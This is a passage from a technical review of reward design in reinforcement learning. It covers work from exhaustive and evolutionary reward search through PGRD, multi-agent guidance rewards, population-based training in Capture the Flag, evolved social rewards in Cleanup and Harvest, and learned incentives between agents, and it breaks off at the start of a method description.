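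So the search had partly found a correction for the initial values in this agent's table. Critics in the 2020s later called such rewards overfitted to the learner.

### Boxes and play

In 1950, Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without being fed for it. In their second experiment, Singh and colleagues tested whether a search for the best reward would also produce behaviour with no obvious benefit.

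The grid is the same, but two of the corners now hold boxes. A closed box can contain food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The reward can depend on the agent's hunger and the state of both boxes, and the search covered 54,000 candidates. In one condition the closed boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food until halfway. Singh and colleagues give the best reward for each:

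| Situation | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both columns a hungry agent does better when a box is half-open than when neither is, whether or not there is food inside. Agents with the second reward therefore spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew how to open the boxes and began to eat at a nearly constant rate, while agents rewarded for fitness alone only then had to start learning. If the search had measured fitness over only the first 10,000 steps, all 54,000 candidates would have scored zero.

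The agents with the best reward also ran between the two boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box takes fewer, so running is better than waiting. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. As with thirst, the best reward struck a balance. Under some other candidate rewards, agents kept both boxes open for longer but didn't stop to eat.

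Despite the size of these numbers, the search was not fully automatic. Singh and colleagues set the rate at which boxes close so that running would be worthwhile, and they used their experience with these worlds to choose which reward values to try.

### Evolving the reward as a program

Exhaustive search can't handle rewards with many more entries. The Hungry-Thirsty reward has four, one for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. With two more such facts it would have 16, and a search at the same resolution would cover 3,240⁴ candidates, or about 10¹⁴.

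*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the table with a program that takes facts about the agent's state and returns a reward. Niekum evolved the programs with PushGP, a genetic programming system whose language can in principle express any computable function. He scored each program by the fitness of agents that learned from it across a range of Hungry-Thirsty worlds.

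When the programs received only hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search, because evolution wasn't restricted to a fixed list of values. When Niekum added the agent's two coordinates as inputs, progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but the final reward was slightly better. In two further tests he added two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, and evolution slowed only a little. These results support the claim that evolution can handle a larger space of rewards. The paper doesn't report how much computing was used, so it doesn't show whether evolution finds a good reward with fewer training runs than the exhaustive search needed for its 3,240 candidates.

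In a longer study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) say such a search might be especially useful when the agent faces a range of environments, when its environment changes, or when its life is short. W. Langdon, who catalogued the study in a bibliography of genetic programming, describes the improvement as statistically significant but apparently slight in an unchanging world, and larger when the world changed or the agents were short-lived. One would expect this if the reward mainly helps an agent learn faster, because an agent with an ordinary reward would catch up given enough time in a stable world.

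Niekum also explains why he didn't restrict the search to potential-based shaping, the form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. Eric Wiewiora had shown in 2003 that such a bonus is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, and its effect can disappear as the agent learns. Niekum wanted rewards that define a new, easier problem whose solution is close to that of the original. Without the restriction, the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, so the designer can tell only from the outer score whether the agent still does what they wanted.

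### Policy gradient for reward design

Both kinds of search train new agents for every candidate. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), a method that improves the reward during the life of a single agent. PGRD grew out of an explanation of why unusual rewards help. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, they argue that a well-designed reward can make up for limits on an agent's computation, most clearly limits on how far ahead it can plan.

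The agent in PGRD has a model of its world, which gives the probability T(o′ | o, a) of observing o′ after taking action a at observation o. Its reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(o, a) = θ₁φ₁(o, a) + θ₂φ₂(o, a) + …

The features φ are facts such as "there is food here", and PGRD adjusts the weights θ. At every step the agent plans d moves ahead. With no lookahead, an action's score is simply its reward, Q₀(o, a) = R(o, a). Each further move of planning adds the best score the agent can expect from the next position:

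Q_d(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max Q_{d−1}(o′, b)

The sum is over the possible next observations. The agent then chooses actions with probabilities

μ(a) = exp(τQ_d(o, a)) ÷ Σ exp(τQ_d(o, b))

where a larger τ makes it favour the best action more strongly. Most of the experiments used τ = 100. If two actions have equal scores, the agent takes each half the time. If a change in the weights then adds 0.01 to the score of one of them, the agent takes that action 73% of the time.

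Seen this way, the planner is a function that takes reward weights and returns behaviour, and every step of it is almost everywhere smooth enough to differentiate. PGRD multiplies two effects: how the designer's objective changes with the agent's behaviour, and how the behaviour changes with the weights. Existing policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in the direction that increases return, can estimate the first from experience. For the second, the gradient of the action scores follows the same recursion as planning:

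∇Q_d(o, a) = ∇R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b\*)

where b\* is the best action at o′. The agent can therefore compute the scores and their gradients together. After each action it makes two updates:

z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a)

θ ← θ + α(r_O z − λθ)

The vector z is a fading record of which changes to the weights would have made the agent's recent actions more likely. The number r_O is the designer's own reward, which serves as the outer score here. When r_O is high, the weights move in the direction that makes those actions more likely. The last term stops the weights from growing without limit.

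Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights settle at a stable point, typically a local optimum, under conditions that include a fixed model, shrinking learning steps and a positive λ. The experiments used constant steps and λ = 0, and in some of them the agent was still learning its model, so the evidence that PGRD works in these cases comes from the results rather than the proof.

### How planning depth changes the value of a good reward

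The main test was a 3 × 3 world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The designer's reward was 1 per worm. The agents looked between 0 and 6 moves ahead, and each lived for 5,000 steps.

PGRD gave no improvement at a planning depth of 6. The worm was never more than six steps away, so these agents' plans could always reach it, and the designer's reward was already a good guide. At every smaller depth, agents that adapted their reward did clearly better than agents that kept the designer's. Both groups learned their model of the world as they went, so the difference came from the reward.

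The choice of features also mattered. When the reward had a separate weight for every pair of observation and action, agents at every planning depth approached the best possible result. A more compact version included the designer's reward and bonuses for places and actions the agent hadn't tried lately. With this version, agents that planned three to five moves ahead reached the best result faster, but agents that planned fewer than three moves ahead never reached it.

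Sorg and colleagues also prove that the version with a weight for every pair can produce any policy, even if the agent's model of the world is wrong. To test this, they gave the planner a map that left out the walls between the corridors. Agents at every planning depth tested eventually reached the best result, but learning took more than ten times as long, and agents that planned further ahead on the false map learned more slowly. The proof also shows that such a reward may have little to do with a goal. With enough weights, a reward function can cancel the planner's errors one by one and become a list of what to do in each situation, which is no use in a different world or with a different planner.

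With PGRD, the designer doesn't have to train thousands of agents, but still needs some trial and error. For each planning depth in the worm experiments, Sorg and colleagues tried many combinations of learning settings and reported the best.

### One guidance reward for each team member

Liu, Singh, Lewis and Qin extended the problem to teams, first in a conference paper and then in the 2014 article. Let R_O be the team's objective, and let each agent i learn from its own guidance reward Rᵢ. In the formulation of Liu, Singh and colleagues, in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, the team's result over a history h is its average reward per step:

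U(h) = (1/|h|) Σ R_O(hₜ)

The best guidance rewards for n agents are

(R₁\*, …, Rₙ\*) = arg max over (R₁, …, Rₙ) of E[U(h)]

where h comes from all n agents acting together in the environment, each guided by its own reward.

The maximum is over the whole set of rewards at once. A reward that is best for agent 1 with one partner may be useless with another. For example, if one agent has a reason to explore, it may be best for its partner to have a reason to stay at home, and vice versa. Unlike the fixed formula of a difference reward, this definition takes the agents' limits into account, because those limits determine which histories occur.

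The two approaches solve different problems. A difference reward reduces the noise that other agents add to an agent's reward, but it doesn't help a planner that can't look far enough ahead.

### Planners whose partners keep changing

Each agent in the experiments has a planner and a reward-learner. Before every move, the planner uses an algorithm called UCT to simulate T possible futures, each D steps long. In these simulations it favors actions that have turned out well so far, but still tries neglected ones. It then takes the action with the best estimated result. The reward-learner uses PGRD to adjust the planner's guidance reward. The agents can't communicate, so each relies on its record of what its partner has done in similar situations.

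Agent 1's environment therefore includes agent 2's reward-learner. If agent 2's reward changes so that it leaves the shelter more often, agent 1's record still shows agent 2 usually in the shelter, and agent 1's plans will be wrong until the record reflects the new behaviour. Meanwhile, agent 1's reward-learner is using experience from before the change to estimate which way to adjust its weight. Liu and colleagues warned that this could stop the rewards from settling, or trap them at poor values.

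They also set themselves a harder test than showing that a better reward exists. If the candidates include the team's own objective, the best guidance rewards can't do worse than it, and for limited agents they may do better. This is weak mitigation, which doesn't count the computation used in the search. Strong mitigation means that the agents are still better off when that computation is counted. Jeshua Bratman and co-workers had introduced the distinction for single agents in 2012. An agent with 0.8 seconds for each decision could use all of it to plan with the objective, or use some of it to improve its reward and plan a little less. Strong mitigation requires the second choice to give a better result.

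### Food-Shelter and Pursuit

In Food-Shelter, two agents share a grid seven cells high and five wide. Food appears at the top of one of five corridors and moves to another when an agent gathers it. The shelter is at the bottom, and at each step it breaks with probability 0.3 and stays broken until an agent repairs it. The team gets 1 for gathering food and −1 for every step on which the shelter is broken. A trip to the food and back takes at least 12 moves. If nobody stays to repair the shelter, it is broken for nine or ten of those moves on average, so the agents do much better if one gathers while the other repairs.

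In Pursuit, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid try to pin a fleeing prey in a corner. The team gets a reward of 1 for each capture, and the agents have no natural division of labour.

The guidance reward was the same in both worlds:

Rᵢ(h) = R_O(h) + θᵢ(1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since agent i was last at its present location. The bonus is multiplied by 0 if the agent has just stayed where it was, by 0.5 if it was there two steps ago, and by 0.9 if it was there ten steps ago. A positive weight θᵢ makes it worthwhile to explore, and a negative one makes it worthwhile to stay on familiar ground. Both weights started at 0, so the agents began with the team's objective.

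Liu and colleagues compared three systems. In the first, both agents planned with the objective throughout. In the second, each learned its own weight. In the third, the agents learned a single shared weight, which moved by the average of their two estimates. Planning depth ranged from 2 to 8 steps and the number of simulated futures from 50 to 500. The results for Food-Shelter are averages over 100 trials of 5,000 steps each.

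| | Food-Shelter | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Separate weights | One shared weight |
| Second | One shared weight, slightly behind | Separate weights |
| Worst | Team objective only, far behind | Team objective only |

The ranking held for every amount of computing time per decision. This is strong mitigation, since the time spent adjusting the rewards counts towards the total. The result is an average over the agents' whole lives, so it includes what they lost while their rewards were still poor. Liu and colleagues didn't tune PGRD's settings for these experiments.

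In most runs of Food-Shelter, the two agents' weights diverged. One agent learned a slightly positive weight and went looking for food, while the other learned a slightly negative one and stayed at the shelter. Both had started in the same place with the same reward and no assigned roles. Even a small bonus can decide which way an agent goes when it can't plan far enough ahead to reach food. In the conference version, the second agent's weight ended closer to zero, and runs in which the weights didn't diverge had worse results.

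In Pursuit, both agents learned roughly the same positive weight. A shared weight did better there because the agents had only one number to learn and didn't need separate weights. Separate rewards let agents take on different roles, but they also make learning harder for the team.

Another test added a "stay" action to Food-Shelter. The action helps at the shelter but is useless to an agent looking for food, and it gives every planner more possibilities to consider. In teams guided by the objective, the food gatherer wasted 1,113 moves staying put with one planner setting and 683 with another. In teams that learned their rewards, it wasted 185 and 140.

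The advantage in specialisation depended on short-sighted planning. By Liu and colleagues' specialisation score, teams with learned rewards divided the work much more clearly at most planning depths, but at the greatest depth, teams guided by the objective specialised at least as well. Eight moves are enough to reach the end of any corridor from the shelter, so an agent planning that far ahead could see the food in its plans and no longer needed a bonus to go and look for it. The same pattern appeared with the worm. A designer with more computing power might prefer to use it for planning.

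### Changing the partner or the size of the team

Liu and colleagues also showed that the learned rewards depended closely on the agents, by varying the information in each agent's record of its partner. In the main Food-Shelter runs, the record related the partner's actions only to the partner's location. When it also included the agent's own location and that of the food, with the world, objective and planner unchanged, the team did worse. On average both weights stayed negative, so neither agent had a bonus for exploring. In Pursuit, where the three positions depend on one another, the fuller record worked best. Learned rewards still beat the objective with all seven kinds of record they tried, even though the rewards themselves varied with the record.

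Liu and colleagues kept each agent with the same partner for life, so we can't tell from their results whether a reward is good for a team member in general or only with a particular teammate. A gatherer that explores and a repairer that stays home work well together, but two gatherers from different teams would let the shelter fall apart.

An experiment with two agents also can't show how well the method scales. Liu and colleagues note that the computing needed to learn the rewards doesn't grow with the team, because each agent learns its own in parallel. But in a team of ten, each agent would have to predict nine others whose rewards were all changing, and its estimate of how its own weight affected the team's result would include the effects of their adjustments. Two agents can also divide two jobs by moving apart on a single scale from staying to exploring, but dividing five jobs would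 need a reward with more features, which someone would have to choose.

The gridworlds were also easier than the settings in later work in two ways. The agents' planners had an exact model of the world, and both agents were judged by the same objective, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

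## 2018 to 2021: Evolving rewards in populations of deep learning agents

Liu and colleagues' agents planned with an exact model of a small grid. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers evolved rewards for agents that learned with deep neural networks, often from the pixels on a screen. Such an agent may need billions of steps of practice, so training new agents for every candidate reward takes a great deal of computation. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, avoided much of this computation by changing the rewards while the agents were still learning. It used the method first in a team game, where teammates want the same result, and then in games where each player gains by leaving the work to others.

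### Population-based training

Population-based training runs many agents in parallel and compares them at intervals. Weaker agents copy the settings of stronger ones and perturb them. If the settings include the weights of a reward function, the rewards evolve while the agents learn. The whole search takes about as much computation as training the population once.

As in any Lamarckian search, a reward can score well because of skills the agent inherited. The method also produces a sequence of rewards, each suited to agents at a certain stage of training, so the last one may not suit an untrained agent.

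### Internal rewards in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each team has two players, who try to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it home. A player can tag an opponent, who then drops the flag if carrying it and returns to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. *Science* published the work in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

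An agent takes 4,500 actions in a game, and agents that received a reward only for the final result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag or having a teammate capture it. If ρₜ is the event at step t and wₚ is agent p's table of 13 weights, the two loops are:

inner loop: change agent p's policy to increase E[Σ γᵗ wₚ(ρₜ)]

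outer loop: change wₚ to increase P(agent p's team wins)

Each agent started with reward weights of random size, between 0.1 and 10. The procedure used past results to estimate how often a team of two copies of one agent would beat two copies of another. If one agent's estimated win rate reached 70%, the other copied its policy, reward weights and settings. Each copied reward weight or setting then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, so on average fewer than one of the 13 reward weights changed. The agent then had to play 1,000 games before it could change again.

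The researchers had decided in advance that eight of the events were good and five were bad. Because a 20% change can't turn a positive weight into a negative one, evolution could only adjust how much each event mattered.

Over the 450,000 games of training, the agents' reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

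In a tournament with 40 people who had experience of such games, pairs of trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. The agents reacted faster than people, so Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (*Capture the Flag*, 2019) also tested agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against these delayed agents.

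New opponents could still find weaknesses in the agents. Two professional game testers practised against a pair of agents on one fixed map, studied the routes the agents preferred, and after six hours could beat them consistently. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, the testers won only 25% of games, even after twelve hours of practice.

These results come from several innovations at once, including a network with a fast and a slow memory. Comparing two simpler versions without the slow memory isolates the effect of the evolved rewards. Both used population-based training, but one learned from Quake's standard points and the other from evolved rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues tested them on a game the agents hadn't trained on, Capture the Flag without opponents, in which two copies of an agent fetch as many flags as they can. The version with standard points scored 14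 flags per match and the version with evolved rewards 23. Adding the slow memory to the second version raised its score to 37, so the memory contributed more than the rewards on this test.

Even the gain from 14 to 23 may not come entirely from evolution. Quake's standard scoring gives 6 points for a capture, 5 for a teammate's capture and fewer for four other events, but none for the remaining seven, which include all five bad events. The evolved rewards used all 13. A control group with random, unchanging weights for all 13 events would have shown how much the extra information helped by itself. The experiments also didn't include new agents trained from the start on the final weights, so they don't show whether evolution had found a good reward or a good sequence of changes to it.

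### Searches that retrain every agent

Other researchers kept the design that needs more computation, in which each candidate reward is used to train a new agent from scratch. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) searched for the weights of rewards used to train simulated bodies to walk or stand up. They trained up to 1,000 agents per search, 100 at a time, and scored each by a simple measure such as distance travelled. They then chose the next weights to try using a statistical model of the scores so far. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018) had used the same approach for robot navigation, searching first for the reward and then for the shape of the agent's network, because a joint search would have been too large.

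The reward search was compared with a search of the same size that kept the standard reward and tuned the learning settings instead. On the hardest task, in which a humanoid had to travel as far as possible, one learning algorithm did 489% better with the reward search. With a second algorithm, the reward search did better on only two of the four tasks. The benefit therefore depended on the learning algorithm, even though every agent learned alone.

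Faust and colleagues also noticed that agents with similar scores could behave differently. In videos of agents learning to stand up, those selected on the standard reward jumped and fell over in a loop, while those selected on height alone rose steadily to just above a kneeling position, so neither group stood up properly.

Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, searched a set of only eight candidate reward functions, few enough to check every one. The agent controlled the right-hand paddle in the video game Pong. At each moment, a candidate gave a reward of 0 or 1 depending on which of three places the ball was in, behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles or behind the agent's own. The search scored candidates on three goals: points won, points lost and rally length, which stood for cooperation. Every million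 steps, it removed the worst candidate for each goal and added new ones.

To produce agents that win, the search chose the obvious reward of 1 when the ball is behind the opponent. To produce agents that lose, it chose a reward of 0 everywhere, which works because an agent that learns nothing loses nearly every point. To produce cooperation, it chose a less obvious reward of 1 both while the ball is in play and when the opponent has missed it. Rallies under this reward lasted 187 steps on average, compared with 96 for random play. A reward only for keeping the ball in play did equally well, so adding an incentive to win points did not shorten rallies.

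The same experiment shows how the elimination rule can affect the result. Training with a more conventional reward, which gave 1 only when the agent scored, led to slightly more points on average than training with the evolved one (361 per test against 337). But in one test, after three million steps, the agent trained with the conventional reward won no points. Muszyński and colleagues calculated that this result would have kept that reward out of the final round 39% of the time.

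### Cleanup and Harvest

Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together, so the search could score an agent's reward by how often its team won. This does not work in a social dilemma, where the reward that earns one player the most points may harm everyone else. Wang, Hughes and colleagues evolved rewards for two such games in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019). In both games, five players spend 1,000 steps on a grid, and each gets 1 point for every apple it collects.

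In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in an aquifer elsewhere. The apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and above a certain level they stop growing. An episode starts with no apples and a dirty aquifer, so somebody has to leave the field and clean. Cleaning gives no reward, and the players who stayed in the field get the apples.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back once an area is bare. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples, but any player can take the apples that others leave.

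Players in both games can also tag one another, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target. Tagging lets players punish those who take too much, but it can also ruin the group's score.

### A reward that depends on what others receive

Wang and colleagues kept the points from the game and added a second reward:

rᵢ = rᵢ(game) + u(fᵢ)

The list fᵢ contains one number for each of the five players, with player i's own number first. A very small neural network turns the list into a reward:

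u(f) = v₁ max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

w₁ and w₂ are lists of five weights, so the network has 14 adjustable numbers in all, and evolution sets them.

In the version that worked best, which Wang and colleagues call retrospective, a player's number in the list is a fading total of its recent points:

eⱼ ← 0.975eⱼ + rⱼ(game)

An apple adds 1 to this total, and about half of that is left after 27 steps. The other version, called prospective, uses each player's own learned estimate of the points it will get in the near future.

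Such a network can make cleaning worthwhile. Suppose it adds up all five players' totals and multiplies the sum by 0.05. If player 1 stays in the field, apples are scarce and each player collects one every 20 steps. The totals then average 2, and player 1 gets 0.05 per step from its own apples plus 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from the network. If player 1 cleans instead, the other four each collect an apple every ten steps and their totals average 4. Player 1 collects no apples but gets 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 per step from the network. Cleaning therefore raises its reward by 0.25 per step, even though it loses the 0.05 from its own apples. The network also shortens the delay, because the cleaner's reward rises as soon as the others start to eat.

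### Two populations with different scores

Wang and colleagues trained a population of 50 agents in 500 parallel games. In the simplest design, each agent had its own reward network, which population-based training copied and altered along with the agent's other settings. It selected each network by the points its own agent scored.

In the main design, policies and reward networks formed two separate populations:

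1. For each game, the procedure drew five policies and one reward network at random, and gave all five players that network.
2. The players played an episode, and each policy learned from its own points plus the network's reward.
3. Each policy's score moved slightly towards the points that its player had earned. The network's score moved slightly towards the points of all five players together.
4. After a waiting period, policies with low scores could copy better policies, and networks with low scores could copy better networks, with small random changes.

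Each new episode counted for only 0.1% of the updated score, because a single game is weak evidence of how good a policy or network is. The waiting period was four million steps, or 4,000 episodes, after which less than 2% of a score came from episodes before the period began. The random changes raised or lowered a network's weights by 0.1. Unlike in Capture the Flag, a weight could therefore change sign, so evolution could turn a reward for other players' success into a penalty.

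Networks and policies were matched at random, so no network could succeed by suiting one particular policy. But this also makes a network's score harder to interpret, because the players in a game had learned most of their behaviour under other networks. A network could affect its own score through the learning that took place during its games. The agents also received their latest extra reward as an input, so they might have learned to act differently under different networks, which would affect the scores too. The problem would have shrunk as the networks copied one another and became more alike. Even so, Wang and colleagues evolved the policies and rewards together in their comparisons, and didn't test how well new agents would learn under a finished network.

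### Individual and shared selection compared

Wang and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing who played together. Random matching drew players without regard to their behaviour. Assortative matching ranked agents by their recent cooperation and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, the ranking used the time an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it used how far an agent's points had fallen below the group's average, so an agent that was merely bad at finding apples would also rank high.

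| Reward network | Matching | Group's points in Cleanup | Group's points in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by all five | Random | Very high | Very high |

A group in Harvest gets 400 points if everyone picks apples as fast as possible and the supply runs out. The shared networks did as well as the individual networks with assortative matching, and as well as inequity aversion, a reward that Edward Hughes and co-workers designed by hand in 2018. Inequity aversion responds to a player getting more or less than the others.

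A simple calculation explains the difference between individual and shared networks. Imagine a milder form of Cleanup in which some apples grow anyway. Each player who cleans makes 100 more apples grow, which the five players share equally, and loses 30 apples that it could have picked in that time. These are the gains and losses compared with a group in which nobody cleans:

| Players who clean | Each cleaner | Each free rider | Whole group |
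|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | 20 | 70 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 | 280 |
| 5 | 70 | – | 350 |

A player that cleans ends up with 10 fewer apples than if it hadn't, whatever the others do. Under random matching, cleaners and free riders have equally helpful partners on average, so agents whose reward network makes them clean get lower scores and their networks die out. Under assortative matching, cleaners play with cleaners and get 70 apples, while free riders play with free riders and get 0, so selection on individual scores favours networks that encourage cleaning.

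A shared network gets the group's score, so the search compares scores of 350 and 0 and needs no information about which agents cooperate. A selfish network also cannot benefit from generous ones, because each game has only one network.

Assortative matching without a reward network failed for a different reason. Each agent still learned only from the apples it collected itself during its games, so regardless of which agents it was matched with, training gave it little incentive to clean.

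The shared design still had one selfish pressure, because the policies with the most individual points were the ones copied. In Cleanup this favours players who stay in the field, but learning under the shared network evidently outweighed it. Points were less equal in Cleanup than in Harvest even when the group did well, as one would expect if some players did more of the cleaning.

In Harvest, players with the retrospective shared network earned nearly equal points and kept collecting apples until much later in the episode than players without a network. They also tagged each other less than players with individual or prospective networks, and each tag removes 51 points from the group. Prospective networks usually did worse and were less stable. Wang and colleagues think this is because these networks were of little use until the agents had learned to estimate their future points.

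### What the evolved networks rewarded

In Cleanup, one of the network's two outer weights, v₁ and v₂, evolved to nearly zero, so only half the network had much effect. Wang and colleagues interpret that half as making other players' points rewarding in themselves. In Harvest, both outer weights were large but had opposite signs.

Opposite signs allow a reward that rises and then falls. For example, if s is the sum of the players' recent totals, a network could compute

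u = max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 10)

This gives 5 when s is 5, 10 when s is 10, and 5 again when s is 15. Players with such a reward benefit when the group eats at a moderate rate and lose when it eats too fast. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed a reward like this to stop the players from using up the apples, but they didn't test this interpretation by altering the weights.

The inner weights were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Because a player's partners changed from game to game, there was no reason for a network to treat the second player in the list differently from the third.

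### Players with a different reward

In evolutionary theory, the main problem with generous behaviour is that a selfish individual can exploit it. The shared design rules this out by giving every agent in a game the same reward. The result therefore shows that a designer who controls every learner can find a reward under which they cooperate, but not that agents with this reward would do well among agents with a different one.

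There are reasons to doubt that they would. In the calculation above, a free rider among four cleaners gets 80 and each cleaner gets 50. The evolved Cleanup network might make this worse. If it rewards a player whenever others collect apples, an exploiter's apples count as much as anyone else's, and the cleaners have no incentive to stop cleaning. The Harvest network could in principle penalise players when somebody takes too much, but this helps only if they learn to respond, for example by tagging the culprit. When Wang and colleagues let different rewards compete in the same games, under individual selection and random matching, the selfish rewards won.

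Wang and colleagues do not report replacing one of the five trained players with an agent rewarded only for its own apples. Such an experiment would measure both the group's points and the gap in points between the new agent and the others. It should include a new agent that keeps learning, because a fixed one may never discover how to exploit the others. In 2021, DeepMind researchers, including some of the same authors, released Melting Pot, a set of tests that places trained agents with unfamiliar partners in games including versions of Cleanup and Harvest. It offers a standard way to check whether agents still cooperate when their partners change.

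If a designer does control all the players, a simpler option is to reward each player with the group's total points. That signal is noisy, but with five players the noise may be tolerable, and the Cleanup network seems to have evolved towards something similar. Wang and colleagues didn't include this reward in their comparisons, so we can't tell how much the evolved networks gained over it. The agents also knew one another's points exactly, which real participants rarely would. Wang and colleagues proposed replacing this knowledge with signals that players can see nearby, such as a smile or a frown, and then adding noise or even deception.

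They compared the shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that follow it do well, even if the individuals who follow it most closely do not. They acknowledged that their model differs from the usual theory of selection between groups, because the policies keep moving from one network to another. Other researchers later used gradients to train incentives, including those that one agent gives to another, or let rewards spread through birth and death without any preset score. Agents with different rewards could then meet in the same world.

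## 2018 to 2022: Training one system to set the incentives of others

A designer that knows how agents learn can calculate how a small change in a reward would alter what they learn next, and use this to decide how to change the reward. PGRD did this for agents that plan. From 2018, researchers extended it to agents that learn, first to single agents, then to teams and to groups whose members reward one another. Two other projects trained a system to set rules for a whole population, one for taxes and one for sharing the returns on an investment.

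### The gradient through one learning step

Let η stand for the adjustable numbers in the reward and θ for those in the learner's policy. The learner takes a step of size α in the direction that raises its own expected reward U:

θ′ = θ + α ∂U/∂θ

U depends on η, so the new policy θ′ does too. The designer has a separate objective J, which depends on how the learner behaves after the step. If the rewards cost the designer something, J also depends on η directly. By the chain rule,

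dJ/dη = ∂J/∂θ′ × dθ′/dη + ∂J/∂η

The factor ∂J/∂θ′ measures how the learner's new policy affects the designer's result. The factor dθ′/dη measures how the reward affects that policy, which the designer can calculate only if given the learner's update rule. The last term is the direct cost.

Suppose a recipient cooperates with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so it cooperates half the time. Cooperating costs it 1, and the designer pays it η for doing so. Its expected reward is U = σ(θ)(η − 1). The slope of σ at 0 is 0.25, so one step of size 1 takes the recipient to θ′ = 0.25(η − 1). Whenever it then cooperates, the designer gains B and pays η. This gives J = σ(θ′)(B − η) and

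dJ/dη = σ(θ′)(1 − σ(θ′)) × 0.25 × (B − η) − σ(θ′)

With no payment, θ′ is −0.25 and the recipient cooperates 43.8% of the time after its step. The gradient is then 0.0615B − 0.438, which is about +0.18 for B = 10 and −0.25 for B = 3, so only the designer with B = 10 starts to pay.

Yet paying would also be worthwhile for the designer with B = 3 if it could wait. If it paid 2 each time the recipient cooperated, the recipient would gain 1 by cooperating and would do so more and more often. The designer would earn less per round than if it paid nothing for the first four steps, but it would earn more from the fifth step and would have made up the loss by the tenth. After 100 steps, the recipient would cooperate about 99% of the time, and the designer would earn about 0.99 per round. Without payment, cooperation would have fallen to about 1% and the designer's earnings to 0.03 per round.

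Smaller learning steps make the problem worse because they shrink the immediate benefit of a payment but not its cost. With a step size of 0.01, B would have to be about 800 before this gradient pointed towards paying anything.

### Learned rewards for single agents and for teams

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) used the gradient for a single agent, without a direct cost. A second network inside the agent computes an extra reward. The policy learns from the game's score plus this reward, and the reward network then changes in the direction that would raise the updated policy's score. Agents with a learned reward beat ordinary ones on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10% on nine of them. But for each game, the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept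 their default settings. A fairer test used five simulated walking bodies, with rewards delayed by 20 steps and no separate tuning for each body. The learned reward helped on four and hurt on the fifth.

A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this method to several agents at once and combines it with an exploration bonus. The best mix in the study apparently gave the learned reward a weight of only 1% and split the rest equally between the game's own reward and the bonus.

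*LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended learned rewards to teams. Agents that receive only a team reward have little reason to behave differently, so *LIIR* also gives each one its own learned reward at every step. It trains the reward networks to increase the team's return, which remains the outer score. In StarCraft II battles, *LIIR* did better than several existing methods for teams. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) later replaced the simple sum of individual and team rewards with a learned, non-linear combination, and *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added human expertise to the individual rewards.

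### Agents that learn to pay one another

In a team, everyone has the same objective and the learned rewards are only guidance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, studied agents with different objectives and let each design rewards for the others. In their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent has a policy and an incentive function, a network that takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and returns a reward for each of those agents. These rewards range from 0 to a maximum of 2 or 3, depending on the game. An agent can't reward itself, penalize others or refuse a reward.

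Training repeats four steps:

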